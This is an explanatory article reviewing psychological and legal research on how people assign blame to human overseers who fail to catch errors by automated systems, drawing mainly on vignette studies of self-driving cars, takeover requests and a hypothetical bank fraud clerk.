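# The duty to intervene: how people judge whether a human overseer should have caught an automated error

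## What it means to say that an overseer should have stepped in

In human oversight of an automated system, an organisation assigns a person, the overseer, to watch the system and to correct or stop it when it errs. Banks, hospitals and factories use human oversight, and some laws require it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires it for high-risk uses of AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the overseer's work into monitoring, which is observing the system's behaviour against some benchmark, and intervening, which ranges from correcting one output to halting the whole process. When the system does harm and the overseer did nothing, people tend to say that the overseer should have stepped in. That remark combines several claims, and most research tests only one or two of them at a time.

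Suppose a bank uses software that freezes any payment it scores as likely fraud, and a clerk reviews the frozen payments and can release them. The software freezes a customer's legitimate deposit on a flat. The clerk leaves it frozen, the deadline passes and the customer loses the flat. Far graver cases have the same structure, such as the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian.

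The software froze the money, and the clerk failed to release it. People readily accept such a failure as a cause of the loss if acting would have prevented it. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) gives the example of a dog owner whose pit bull bites a child in a park, where a leash would have kept the child safe. People give a choice less causal weight when the alternative would have led to the same harm. *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) describes an experiment in which an employer orders a dish containing wine for an employee, who has a severe allergic reaction and dies. Readers gave the employer's choice more causal weight when the other dish he had considered was free of wine than when both contained it. Similarly, if the seller had already let the flat go to someone else that morning, releasing the payment would not have prevented the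 loss.

Duty has two parts, and the clerk can have one without the other. A duty to monitor is the expectation that the clerk watches closely enough to notice errors, and a duty to intervene is the expectation that the clerk acts once an error is, or should be, plain. If the bank tells the clerk to open a case only when a customer complains, the clerk doesn't have to search the queue for errors but must still act on a complaint. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) counts delegating the intervention as part of oversight, so an unsure clerk might meet the duty to intervene by calling the fraud team instead of releasing the payment personally.

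Whether an overseer should have stepped in depends partly on whether they could have. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) list what an effective overseer needs: causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and how to avert it, self-control, and the intention to avert it. In their view, the first three are enough for moral responsibility. They warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. A release button that sends a request to an inbox nobody reads would be another. Self-control includes staying attentive, which a very dull job can make impossible for a normal person. A clerk who has four hundred frozen payments an hour to review, and sees only an amount and a score for each, can press the release button but lacks the knowledge to tell when to press it.

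Whether the clerk deserves blame is a further judgment about the person, and it draws on all of these answers. Blame also differs from liability, the legal finding that someone is responsible for a harm. Alicke mentions the manager of a food plant who followed every safety precaution and is still legally responsible for tainted meat, because the law there doesn't require fault. A bank might likewise owe the customer money even if no one at the bank did anything blameworthy.

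### From harm to blame, step by step

Malle and colleagues describe blame as the result of questions an observer answers in a fixed order. The observer first notices that an event broke a norm, in this case that an honest customer lost a flat. The observer then looks for an agent who caused it, and without one may feel anger or pity but has nobody to blame. The next question is whether the agent acted intentionally. If the clerk left the freeze in place on purpose, the observer weighs the clerk's reasons, and spite will count very differently from a suspicion of money laundering. If the harm was unintended, the observer asks whether the clerk *should* have prevented it (obligation) and whether the clerk *could* have (capacity). Capacity includes both the mental ability to foresee the harm and the physical ability to stop it. The observer blames the clerk for unintended harm only if the observer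 ascribes, or silently assumes, both obligation and capacity.

People usually judge an overseer's obligation before their capacity, because a job title quickly shows much of what the person was obliged to do, while capacity depends on what they knew and what tools and opportunities they had. But knowing about a risk can also create an obligation to take special care, so a clerk who learned last week that the software misreads property deposits has a stronger duty than a newcomer who doesn't know this.

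One set of experiments that Malle and colleagues report supports this order. Participants read about bad events and could ask whatever they liked before deciding who was to blame. They asked mainly about causes at first. Once they knew that a person had caused the event, they asked mainly about intention and, if the act was intentional, about reasons. The same pattern appeared when the experimenters offered participants each type of information and timed their answers, even with a limit of two seconds. The results were less clear for unintended harm, which includes most oversight failures. Participants often asked whether the person could have prevented the harm, but they also asked about background details and other people's part in it.

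A study of an AI error supports the capacity step. In *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues (2024) had people sort photographs of mushrooms with the help of an AI app, then imagine that a friend had fallen ill from a mushroom the app had wrongly approved. In their second study, 501 participants blamed themselves and the AI about equally, and the developers less. They blamed themselves more the more they believed they could have recognised the error. This is a correlation, and people already inclined to self-blame may tell themselves that they ought to have seen the error. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) varied the number of choices people had. Participants overseeing a simulated drone felt less morally responsible for a crash when the interface let them select only one action than when it let them select from two or more.

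### When the wish to blame comes first

Alicke's culpable control model includes much the same factors as the account by Malle and colleagues, but differs on what drives the inquiry. Observers assess personal control by considering whether the person acted freely, whether the conduct produced the outcome, and whether the person wanted or foresaw it. Alicke argues that people react to a harmful event at once and largely unconsciously, with dislike of the outcome or of somebody involved, and that this reaction makes them want to blame. They then review the evidence in what he calls a blame-validation mode, accepting weaker proof, exaggerating how much control the person had, or looking for incriminating facts. An observer who is furious on the customer's behalf would conclude that the clerk *must* have noticed.

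In the best-known experiment, reported in *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992), participants read about a driver who had an accident while speeding home to hide either an anniversary gift or a vial of cocaine from his parents. They named the driver as the primary cause more often when he was hiding cocaine, although the road and the collision were the same. In a later study that Alicke describes, a subway passenger shoots dead one of four teenagers who asked him for money. Some participants learned that the teenagers were gang members, others that they were star athletes collecting for their team. All could then read testimony from three of four witnesses. Of those told about athletes, 75% chose to read more from the prosecution's side, compared with 40% of those told about gang members.

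Malle and colleagues reply that much of this may be ordinary inference. A man rushing to hide cocaine probably drives faster and less carefully than one hiding a present, and the experiment did not measure whether readers assumed so. They also point to four studies in which people gave a first judgment of blame and then received new facts. If a desire to blame drove these judgments, people should have raised their blame readily and resisted lowering it. Instead, participants revised as readily in either direction, and ended at the same level as people who had received all the facts at once. Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018), in *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, still held that people revise their criteria to support an initial hypothesis of blame. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, suggests an intermediate view, that judgments of blame and cause influence each other.

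The updating studies are fairly strong evidence against a general desire to blame. They are weaker evidence against a bias that operates only when the facts are unclear, and Alicke himself expects the effect to shrink when the evidence on control is unambiguous. The facts are often unclear when an overseer fails to intervene. For example, the bank can show what was on the clerk's screen, but not what the clerk took in.

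### Acts, omissions and the loop

People generally judge harm caused by an action more harshly than equal harm caused by an omission (a failure to act). Cushman and Young (2011) give the example of a terminally ill patient. Most people think giving the patient a lethal injection is worse than withholding treatment that would prolong life. If this pattern holds, people should blame the clerk who lets a wrong freeze stand less than a clerk who freezes a good payment by hand.

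Malle and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. An omission breaks a norm only if some norm required action; other causes usually contribute to the outcome, as the software does here; and observers are less sure that a person who did nothing chose to do nothing. An assigned role removes the doubt about whether a norm required action. In their example of a car accident, a passer-by who truly did not see the victim may escape blame, but a police officer may not, because the officer is obliged to look for victims.

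Experiments on roles support the same conclusion. Haidt and Baron (1996), in *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, varied the relationship between the person who did harm and the victim, such as friend or stranger, superior or equal. Participants still judged acts worse than omissions, but the difference was smaller in roles that carried high responsibility. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018) conclude from earlier work that people can judge the same behaviour differently depending on who performed it and which expectations of the role it violated. Haidt and Baron's result may not apply to an overseer who misses an error, because the omissions they studied were deliberate, such as withholding the truth, whereas the overseer typically does not know that there is anything to correct.

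An overseer's failure can look like an act or an omission, depending partly on how the system is designed. Engineers and lawyers distinguish three positions. A human *in the loop* must approve each decision before it takes effect, a human *on the loop* watches the system act and may step in, and a human *out of the loop* has no part once the system runs. If the bank's software only proposes a freeze and the clerk clicks "confirm", the clerk has done something to the customer. If the freeze takes effect automatically and the clerk, through the same inattention, doesn't lift it, the failure is an omission. If the bank employs no reviewer, the question of a missed intervention concerns whoever decided to run the software unwatched.

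### Judging after the event

Observers almost always learn of a missed intervention after the harm, and this affects their judgment in two ways. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, a law article on negligence, defines hindsight bias as the tendency to see a bad outcome as more predictable than it was beforehand, and outcome bias as the tendency to assume that people who cause accidents were careless. Hindsight bias affects how observers judge the clerk's capacity to catch the error ("anyone could see that payment was genuine"), and outcome bias affects how they judge the quality of the clerk's conduct, even when they have no view about what was foreseeable.

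Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured how hindsight affects judgments about precautions. One group reviewed evidence at an imagined administrative hearing and decided whether a city should take further precautions against a flood. Two other groups reviewed parallel materials as a trial, after the flood, and decided whether the city had been negligent. The precaution in dispute was hiring tenders to watch a bridge during the winter. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 24% of the foresight group thought the city should hire them. Across the two hindsight groups, 56.9% thought it should have, even though one of those groups had instructions meant to counter the bias.

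Alicke reports a study of outcome bias based on a case in which a psychiatrist must decide whether to release a patient. Participants learned how the decision turned out and then rated background facts, for example that a court had sent the patient to hospital after an assault in a bar. When the outcome was bad, they blamed the psychiatrist more and thought the facts better supported the option he had rejected.

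This effect of outcomes on blame may be partly a distortion. But a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision, as the law essay *Hindsight Evidence* argues, and the average effect is modest. Malle and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the severity of an outcome correlated at only 0.17 with blame and 0.08 with responsibility. They also identify a confound. In many of these experiments, the person whose action ends badly also held a false belief, such as a homeowner who shoots a supposed burglar and kills his daughter's boyfriend. When researchers held the false belief constant, bad and neutral outcomes drew about the same blame. An overseer who trusts a wrong output also holds a false belief, so what looks like outcome bias against the clerk may partly reflect a fair question about whether the clerk had good reason to trust the software.

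### Stories and mock juries as instruments

Most of this evidence comes from vignette studies. Researchers write a short fictional case, change one detail between versions, and randomly assign participants to read one version. Participants then rate the people involved. Mara and colleagues, for instance, used a scale from 1, "no blame at all", to 7, "the greatest possible amount of blame". Mock jury studies use the same method for trials. Participants review case materials as jurors would and give a verdict or an award. If the versions differ only in the sum that the plaintiff's lawyer demands, for example, the demand explains any difference in the results.

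Studies that use mock juries or short stories sacrifice some realism. *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* notes that mock juries become a weaker guide to real ones when the materials leave out cross-examination or the jurors are college students. Short stories have a related weakness because readers fill in the gaps. Malle and colleagues describe participants as "inferentially hyperactive", searching every detail for hints about motive and care. The layout of a study can matter as much as its content. In one experiment they discuss, a person's bad character raised blame when each participant read about a single person, but not when participants could compare two.

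The main limitation of these studies for understanding oversight is that researchers usually ask about blame or liability and seldom about duty. Malle and colleagues concede that direct evidence on obligation is "sparse", because most experiments use stories in which the obligation is beyond question. Many other researchers ask about "responsibility", a word that Malle and colleagues leave out of their theory because it has been used for causation, intention, obligation and blame alike. Researchers therefore have to infer whether people perceived a duty, and they can easily get this wrong. A low blame rating for the clerk could mean that readers saw no duty to check the payment, or that they saw a duty nobody could have met at four hundred payments an hour. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to keep the error, the screen and the time available the same and change only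 the clerk's job. In one version the bank would have hired the clerk to check every freeze, and in the other the clerk would merely happen to have the queue open.

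## Cars with two drivers: failing to correct an error and making one

In five experiments reported in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge fatal crashes of cars with two drivers. The primary driver drives the car. The secondary driver, the overseer, monitors the primary driver and has the job of intervening when the primary driver errs. Either one can be a human or a machine. Tesla's Autopilot is a rough real-world example of a machine driving while a human watches, and Toyota's Guardian of a human driving while a machine watches.

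In every story in the main experiments, the car kills a pedestrian. In a missed intervention, a man is walking in the car's lane and the next lane is empty. The primary driver stays in the lane, and the overseer does not intervene. In a bad intervention, the man is in the other lane and the primary driver correctly stays in its own, but the overseer takes control and steers into him.

The wording of the stories limits what the results can show. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, prints them in full. In one, a self-driving "robocar" with a "sole passenger Hank" rounds a bend on a mountain road and senses a man ahead, but its brakes fail. It could still change lanes and hurt nobody, but it stays in its lane. Hank can override the car, and the story repeats what will happen if he does and if he doesn't. It then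 says that Hank "decided to not override". Hank could therefore prevent the death and chooses not to. Most real overseers who miss an error are more like a bank clerk who overlooks a wrongly frozen payment than like Hank.

The first study had 786 American participants from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each read about one of four cars (human or machine driving, human or machine watching) and judged one missed intervention and one bad one. They rated on 100-point scales how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death. Participants answered the two questions similarly, so the analysis of the first three studies pools the answers, and the resulting figures combine blame and causal responsibility. Participants in the last two studies rated only blame. None of the studies measured what people thought the overseer had a duty to do.

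In Study 2, 382 people judged the two cars in which a human and a machine shared control, and others judged cars with a single driver. Study 3, with 389 people in the shared-control analysis, turned the story into a dilemma in which either one pedestrian or five must die. In Study 4, 375 people read a realistic news article about missed interventions. In Study 5, 2,000 people chosen to represent the US population read the same article.

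### When only the overseer errs

For bad interventions, it mattered little to participants whether a human or a machine had made the mistake. In Study 1, a driver who made the fatal mistake scored about 64 points higher than one who did not. Being human instead of a machine added about 2 points, and that effect was not reliable after Awad and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they had run. Study 2 found similar effects, with 58 points for the mistake and 3 for being human.

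A human overseer who steered a correctly driven car into the man scored 86.9 on average, and a machine overseer that did the same scored 83.9. The primary drivers, who had done nothing wrong, averaged between 16 and 19.

One of those low scores may be connected to duty. The 2018 version points out that when a human drives and the machine watches, correcting the machine's mistakes isn't the human's job. Participants gave that human only 19 points for the machine's wrong swerve. But the human in the story also has no chance to take the wheel back, so the lack of a duty and the inability to intervene explain the score equally well.

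### When both drivers err

In a missed intervention, either driver could have saved the man, but neither did. Participants rated the human driver about 17 points higher than the machine in both Study 1 and Study 2. The average ratings in the 2018 version show how this gap arises.

| Missed intervention | Rating of the human | Rating of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Human drives, human watches (Study 1) | driver 73.5, overseer 74.0 | none present |
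| Machine drives, human watches (Study 1) | 72.7 | 57.2 |
| Human drives, machine watches (Study 1) | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine drives, machine watches (Study 1) | none present | driver 67.5, overseer 68.5 |
| Human drives alone (Study 2) | 75.7 | 36.3 (ordinary car or its maker) |
| Machine drives alone (Study 2) | 32.6 (passenger) | 75.6 |
| Machine drives, human watches (Study 2) | 70.2 | 59.5 |
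| Human drives, machine watches (Study 2) | 72.8 | 48.5 |

Human drivers and overseers scored between 70 and 78 in every arrangement, but the machine's score depended on its partner. It averaged 68 with a second machine and 57.2 with a human overseer, although it behaved in exactly the same way. The 95% confidence interval for that drop of 10.8 points runs from 6.6 to 15. In Study 2 the drop was larger, from 75.6 for a machine driving alone to 59.5 for one with a human overseer. People blamed the machine less when a human was overseeing it, but they didn't blame the human more. A person who failed to correct a machine scored about the same as a person who failed to correct another person, 72.7 against 74.0.

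Participants also did not excuse the overseer for only watching. In the car with two human drivers, the one who drove and the one who watched got nearly identical scores. Across the five studies, being the overseer instead of the primary driver changed the rating by between minus 7 and plus 2 points, and in the last two studies the effect was indistinguishable from zero. If people do generally judge omissions more mildly than acts, the overseer did not benefit from this here, perhaps because the primary driver had also done nothing more than stay in lane.

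The passenger of the fully automated car is also called Hank and sits in the same car on the same road, but he has no override. He scored 32.6, while Hank with an override scored 70.2. The power to step in raised his score by almost 38 points, even though the story calls him a passenger in both cases and gives him no explicit instruction to keep watch. Readers may have inferred a duty from the override, or they may have thought that anyone who can save a life without giving anything up must do so. The experiment can't separate these explanations. A score of 32.6 is oddly high for a passenger with no controls, and Awad and colleagues suggest that people may see him as accepting some responsibility by getting into the car.

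Other work also finds that people judge the human less harshly as the human does less. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick compared harms caused by human drivers and soldiers with identical harms caused by autonomous vehicles and robot soldiers. People blamed drivers more than users of an autonomous vehicle, and they shifted blame to manufacturers and technology executives as the human became less involved. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) reviews earlier studies and attributes part of this decline in blame to how much control people think the human has. Hank's override gives him all the control he needs, which may be why sharing the car with a machine did so little to reduce his blame.

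### How large is the gap?

The later studies found a gap in the same direction but of a different size. With the news article, the 375 online participants blamed the human 10.7 points more than the machine. In the representative sample the gap was 2.6 points, with a standard error of 0.9, so the true figure is probably between 1 and 4. The two studies used the same article and ran two months apart, so the format cannot explain the smaller gap. But the samples differed. The median age was 49 in the representative sample and 32 or 33 in the first three studies, which recruited from the same online marketplace as Study 4. The representative sample blamed the machine about 5 points more and the human about 3 points less than the online participants did.

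Awad and colleagues stress that the tendency to blame the human more was widespread. It appeared in 33 of the 40 demographic subgroups with at least 50 members, and most of the exceptions were small. The researchers expect juries to lean towards absolving car makers, because people go easier on the machine when a human has also erred. That would leave makers under too little pressure to improve their designs, so the researchers suggest that federal safety rules may be needed to provide that pressure. As a precedent, they cite the period before the 1960s, when car makers largely escaped liability for injuries to occupants because people put crashes down to the driver.

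The argument is harder to accept with a gap of 2.6 points than it was with one of 17. In the representative sample the machine still scored about 66 out of 100, so people did not excuse it. Real jurors also hear evidence and instructions, and their verdicts depend on much more than a first reaction. On the other hand, Awad and colleagues could point to press coverage of Tesla's first fatal Autopilot crash, in 2016. Neither the car nor the driver braked for a lorry, and a rumour quickly spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. Investigators found no evidence for it. This is only one anecdote, but it matches the pattern in the stories.

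### The passive overseer and the wrong one

The regression table in the 2020 paper lets a reader predict the rating of any driver. A regression of this kind treats a rating as a starting value plus an amount for each feature of the driver. For bad interventions in Study 1, the equation is

rating = 18.7 + 2.1 × human + 64.3 × mistake

and for missed interventions it is

rating = 60.5 + 16.9 × human − 1.8 × overseer.

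Each word equals 1 if it describes the driver and 0 if it doesn't. A human overseer who wrongly takes over is human and has made the mistake, so the prediction is 18.7 + 2.1 + 64.3 = 85.1. For a human overseer who does nothing while the machine drives into the man, it is 60.5 + 16.9 − 1.8 = 75.6. For the machine that was driving, it is 60.5, because neither of the other terms applies. The actual averages for the two human overseers were 86.9 and 72.7, respectively. The predictions are slightly off because the equations add the same amount for being human in every type of car.

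In these results, people judge the overseer who acts wrongly more harshly than the one who fails to act, by about 10 points in the prediction and 14 in the averages. The difference between acting and failing to act may not explain the whole gap, because the figures for the two overseers come from separate equations fitted to separate stories, and the stories differ in other ways too.

One difference is that an overseer who wrongly swerves is the only one at fault, while a passive overseer shares the fault with the machine. The single-driver cars in Study 2 allow a rough check, since their drivers have nobody to share the fault with. A lone human who steered into the man scored 84.5, and one who stayed on course and hit him scored 75.7, a gap of 9 points. For human overseers in the same study, the gap was 13 points. So perhaps two-thirds of the 13-point gap would remain if the overseer had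 no partner.

Another difference is that, in the main experiments, the brakes fail only in the missed interventions. Participants evidently noticed this. When a human drove an ordinary car, they gave the car or its maker 36.3 points if the brakes had failed and 17.6 if the driver had swerved into the man. Because participants could also blame the broken brakes, they may have given the passive driver a lower score.

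Study 3 happens to remove that difference, since the brakes fail in all of its stories, and the gap disappeared. A human overseer who let the car run into five people when it could have hit one scored 41.6, and an overseer who steered it away from one person and into five scored 38.0. This comparison isn't conclusive, because someone dies whatever the overseer does, and participants rated drivers who chose the worse outcome far lower than the erring drivers in Studies 1 and 2. But it suggests that the 14-point gap is a poor estimate of how much worse people think it is to intervene wrongly than to miss an error.

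Another problem is that the bad intervention is strange. Readers are told that the car will run over and kill the man if Hank overrides it, and then he does. Some readers must have wondered whether he meant to kill. A real overseer who overrides a correct system usually believes the system is wrong. For example, a nurse might cancel a correct drug dose because it looks too high. We can't tell from these experiments how people would rate an honest mistake like that.

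Still, the averages give some idea of the incentives overseers would face if people judged them this way. Awad and colleagues worry that drivers might learn to shift blame onto the machine, for instance by not correcting its mistaken override. Suppose an overseer cares only about avoiding blame, expects none if nobody is hurt, and thinks the machine is wrong with probability *p*. The expected blame for staying passive is 72.7 × *p*. The expected blame for overriding is 86.9 × (1 − *p*), because the override does harm only if the machine was right. Overriding therefore brings less expected blame once *p* exceeds 86.9 ÷ (86.9 + 72.7), or about 54%. An overseer indifferent between the two errors would step in at 50%, so even at face value the extra blame for a wrong override would make people only slightly more hesitant. The main danger for oversight is that a threshold near 50% is often far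 too high. When a needless override would do little harm and a missed error would kill someone, an overseer should step in at a much lower probability.

### Does blame follow the broken norm?

A simple explanation of these judgments would be that people blame whoever broke a norm, whether it was a person or a machine. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found evidence for this in *Who's to Blame?*. They ran three studies with 628 participants, using stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. In each story a human and a machine acted independently, and the stories varied whether an agent broke a norm or followed it. Participants blamed the norm-breaker more, and the effect was the same size for humans and machines. In the third study, blaming one agent more went with blaming the other less, regardless of which was the machine.

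The bad interventions fit this account well, because one driver broke a norm and got the blame. The missed interventions fit less easily. Both drivers failed to avoid a man they could have avoided, so they should have scored about the same if only the broken norm counted. But in the first two studies, the human scored 17 points higher.

The overseer's extra duty can't explain why the human scored higher than the machine. Both drivers had to avoid the man, and the human overseer also had to catch the machine's errors, so someone who believes in a strong duty to intervene would expect that duty to account for the gap. But when the human drove and the machine had the extra duty, the human still scored 77.7 and the machine 53.5. That gap is at least as large as the one when the human was the overseer.

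The trade-off in blame that Meier and colleagues observed explains the results somewhat better. If blaming one party lowers blame for the other, a machine should score lower with a human partner, as it did. A human's score should also fall with a machine partner, but in Study 2 it fell much less than the machine's. A human scored 75.7 driving alone and 70.2 overseeing a machine, while the machine's score fell by 16 points when it gained a human overseer.

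A more plausible explanation is that sharing control changes how people see the machine. Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines to human standards when they perceive them as autonomous actors. A car that a human can overrule, or that serves as a human's backup, may look more like equipment. Awad and colleagues leave the cause of the gap open, but they too mention uncertainty about what sort of agent a machine is. Their ratings count against a difference in perceived competence as the cause, since participants thought the human and the machine equally competent both before and after reading about the crash. They did not ask how autonomous the machine seemed, so the explanation based on shared control remains a guess. The gap may also be smaller than the early studies implied, since it was 2.6 points in the representative sample, which is not far from the equal treatment that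 Meier and colleagues report.

### Easy and hard situations

Hank's situation is about as easy as an overseer's can be, because the lane beside him is empty and his override works. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) varied the difficulty, but for drivers who had no overseer. In the larger of its two studies, 317 people read five short stories about mistakes by a human driver or a self-driving car. Each story had a simple, a novel and a complex version. In one story, the driver runs a stop sign that is clearly visible (simple), missing its S (novel) or in thick fog (complex). In another, the driver swerves into a lamppost because of a deer twenty metres ahead, an ostrich at the same distance, or a deer two metres ahead.

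On a scale from 0 to 100, blame averaged about 73 per story in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. This pattern is consistent with people taking account of capacity, and the 26-point fall is larger than any gap between human and machine in the shared cars. Some of the fall may come from differences in obligation instead. In one story, the driver stops behind a broken-down car and makes a passenger late. Overtaking is legal in the simple version, but a double white line forbids it in the novel version, so the driver who waits is obeying the law.

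In the same study, participants blamed the self-driving car more than the human for making the same mistake, the reverse of the pattern for missed interventions. The difference was clear for novel and complex situations but inconclusive for simple ones. When the five stories were analysed separately, it was statistically reliable in only two. Disappointed expectations don't seem to explain the extra blame, because participants had expected a mistake slightly more from the machine than from the human. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard of driving.

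Part of the conflict comes from whether a human was there to share the blame. The drivers in these stories were alone, and in the earlier experiments the machine was blamed less only when it had a human partner. But this doesn't explain why, in Study 2 of the two-driver experiments, a lone machine and a lone human that failed to swerve scored almost the same (75.6 and 75.7), with no sign of a higher standard for the machine.

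Some of the remaining difference may come from how much detail the stories give. In *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) gave 2,647 people a deliberately vague account of a collision at a junction, caused by either a taxi driver or a self-driving car. Participants at first blamed the self-driving car more, by 64.0 to 59.8. They then learned whether the driver had wanted the crash, intended it, could have foreseen it, was good at driving, and had tried to prevent it. After that, blame for the car and the taxi driver no longer differed reliably. The stories about Hank state what each driver could do and what would follow, while those about stop signs and deer are only a few short sentences long, so readers have to fill in the gaps. Stojilović and colleagues doubt that detail explains the whole difference, since an earlier study by Hong, Wang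 and Lanz found more blame for machines even where the story made clear who was at fault.

Stojilović and colleagues also found that people blamed drivers less if they had tried to prevent the crash. In each of the 14 combinations of facts that drew the most blame, the driver had not tried, so an overseer who grabs the wheel and fails would probably be blamed much less than Hank, who makes no attempt. Drivers described as less capable received 4.6 points *more* blame, although a lack of capacity ought to excuse them. The researchers attribute this to their wording, which described general driving skill rather than the chance to avoid this particular crash. An overseer who pleads poor training may therefore be judged more harshly than one who had too little time to react.

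## Handovers that come too late: blame without the ability to act

A driver who had too little time to react seems to have a good excuse, and an automated car can put its driver in that position. In a handover, the car meets a situation it can't deal with and passes control to the driver, sometimes when the danger is already close. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found that average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 75 metres in that time. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when a side task had occupied their minds. Drivers must also reorient themselves to driving, which took between eight and forty seconds in research that Avery cites in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical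 System Failures*. Some road laws therefore set a minimum takeover period, but a car that requires an immediate takeover gives its driver a working override and perhaps no real chance to use it well.

### A demand for immediate takeover

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people take this lack of ability into account. They recruited 250 people with driving licences and analysed answers from 238. Each participant read one of five versions of a story about a driver called Robyn, whose partially automated car has driven itself without trouble for a long time. When the car encounters an unknown situation, it signals Robyn to take over immediately, but Robyn fails to do so and the car crashes.

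In one version, Robyn has been watching the car and the road closely. In two others, Robyn is distracted for a few seconds by looking for a podcast or wondering what to have for dinner. In the last two, the distraction is meant to last minutes, and Robyn is reading news articles or daydreaming about a holiday. Participants used 100-point scales to rate how aware of the situation Robyn would be and whether Robyn could take control successfully, and then how responsible Robyn, the car and its manufacturer each were for the accident. The researchers deliberately left "responsible" broad enough to cover legal, causal and moral views, so the ratings don't measure blame alone, and they don't measure duty.

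Participants held Robyn, the driver, mainly responsible. In the statistical model, responsibility ratings were about 65 points lower for the car than for Robyn, and about 56 points lower for the manufacturer. Participants did not shift responsibility to the car or its manufacturer when Robyn was more distracted.

The researchers used a mediation model, which splits an effect into a chain of links and estimates each one. The chain here runs from distraction to awareness, from awareness to ability, and from ability to responsibility. If people excuse drivers who can't act, distraction should lower responsibility along this chain. The model also allows a direct link from distraction to responsibility, for any effect that doesn't pass through awareness or ability. The published coefficients give these approximate predictions for Robyn:

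| Robyn before the handover | Awareness | Ability to take control | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 81 | 75 | 73 |
| Distracted for seconds | 38 | 45 | 82 |
| Distracted for minutes | 31 | 37 | 90 |

The first two links held. Participants recognised that a distracted driver would be less aware, and each extra point of awareness went with 0.45 points more ability. There was no clear link from ability to responsibility. Each extra point of ability went with only 0.07 points more responsibility, and the 99% confidence interval, from −0.07 to 0.23, includes zero. Distraction lowered Robyn's rated ability by about 34 points, so the estimated reduction in responsibility is 34 × 0.07, or a little over 2 points. Even at the top of the interval, it would be about 8 points.

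Meanwhile, the direct link raised responsibility. With awareness and ability held equal, a distracted Robyn scored about 15 points higher than an attentive one, though the interval runs from almost nothing to 32. Neither the length of the distraction nor its cause made a reliable difference. Participants judged the driver who chose to read the news much like the one whose mind had wandered. The comparison of lengths may be weaker than it looks, because in the published summary the long daydream lasts "a few seconds", the same as the short one. If participants read that wording too, the two daydream stories, which make up half of the comparison, were very similar.

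Beckers and colleagues argue that a driver's responsibility should not exceed their ability to control the car, and they call the mismatch a "culpability gap". They think that if automation has reduced the driver's ability, some responsibility should pass to the automation or its manufacturer. When asked to explain their ratings, the participants mostly reasoned differently. They wrote that the driver was supposed to supervise and not get distracted, or had chosen to buy or drive such a car. Some referred to the manual. The few who mentioned that people are easily distracted or slow to react held the driver less responsible.

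The 65-point gap is also far larger than the gap of about 17 points between human and machine in the early two-driver experiments. The handover may partly explain the difference. Unlike the cars in those experiments, Robyn's car prompts the human to take over, so the last failure before the crash is Robyn's. This explanation is untested because Beckers and colleagues did not include a version in which the car gave no warning.

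### Sixteen crashes after a handover

In Avery's first experiment, 30 Americans eligible for jury service read sixteen short reports of crashes. In each, an AI was driving and told the human to take over before the crash. Participants answered "Who is at fault?" on a scale from 0 (definitely the human driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), with 50 meaning both equally. The average was 12.5. A second group of 30 compared the driver with the AI's developers, and a third group of 30 compared the driver with the company that created the AI. Their averages were 12.5 and 15.4.

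Avery calls this tendency "fumble bias" and argues that people fault the human driver even when the handover left the driver almost no chance of performing well. But in half of the reports, the human had been driving for at least ten minutes when the crash happened. One driver had been in control for an hour and hit another vehicle while changing lanes. Faulting that driver is hardly a bias, and the overall average mixes such cases with late handovers.

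The reports differed in how soon the crash followed the handover and how hard the conditions were. The article's appendix gives the average for each report, and grouping the reports shows that people were more sensitive to the driver's predicament than the headline figure suggests.

| Conditions and time from handover to crash | Driver or AI | Driver or developers | Driver or company |
|---|---|---|---|
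| Light congestion, ten minutes or more | 8.2 | 5.1 | 10.4 |
| Light congestion, shortly afterwards | 13.0 | 13.2 | 15.9 |
| Heavy rain, fifteen minutes or more | 8.8 | 4.1 | 7.9 |
| Heavy rain, a minute or less | 20.1 | 27.5 | 27.3 |

Participants shifted some of the fault away from the driver when the crash came soon after the handover, and shifted more when the handover also happened in heavy rain. The most lenient judgment in the first experiment, 27, was of a driver who had been handed control by the AI in heavy rain moments before the crash, after hours of automated driving. The same report scored 36 when participants were asked about the developers. People evidently consider time and difficulty, but not enough to judge the driver and the other party equally at fault.

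Participants did not give the same weight to fading skill. In four reports, the AI handed over control a couple of times on a typical trip. In four otherwise matching reports, it did so less than once a month. Drivers who rarely take the wheel are likely to be out of practice, yet participants in all three groups faulted them about one point *more*. That difference is too small to mean much, but there is no sign of the leniency we would expect if participants were considering drivers' capacity to act.

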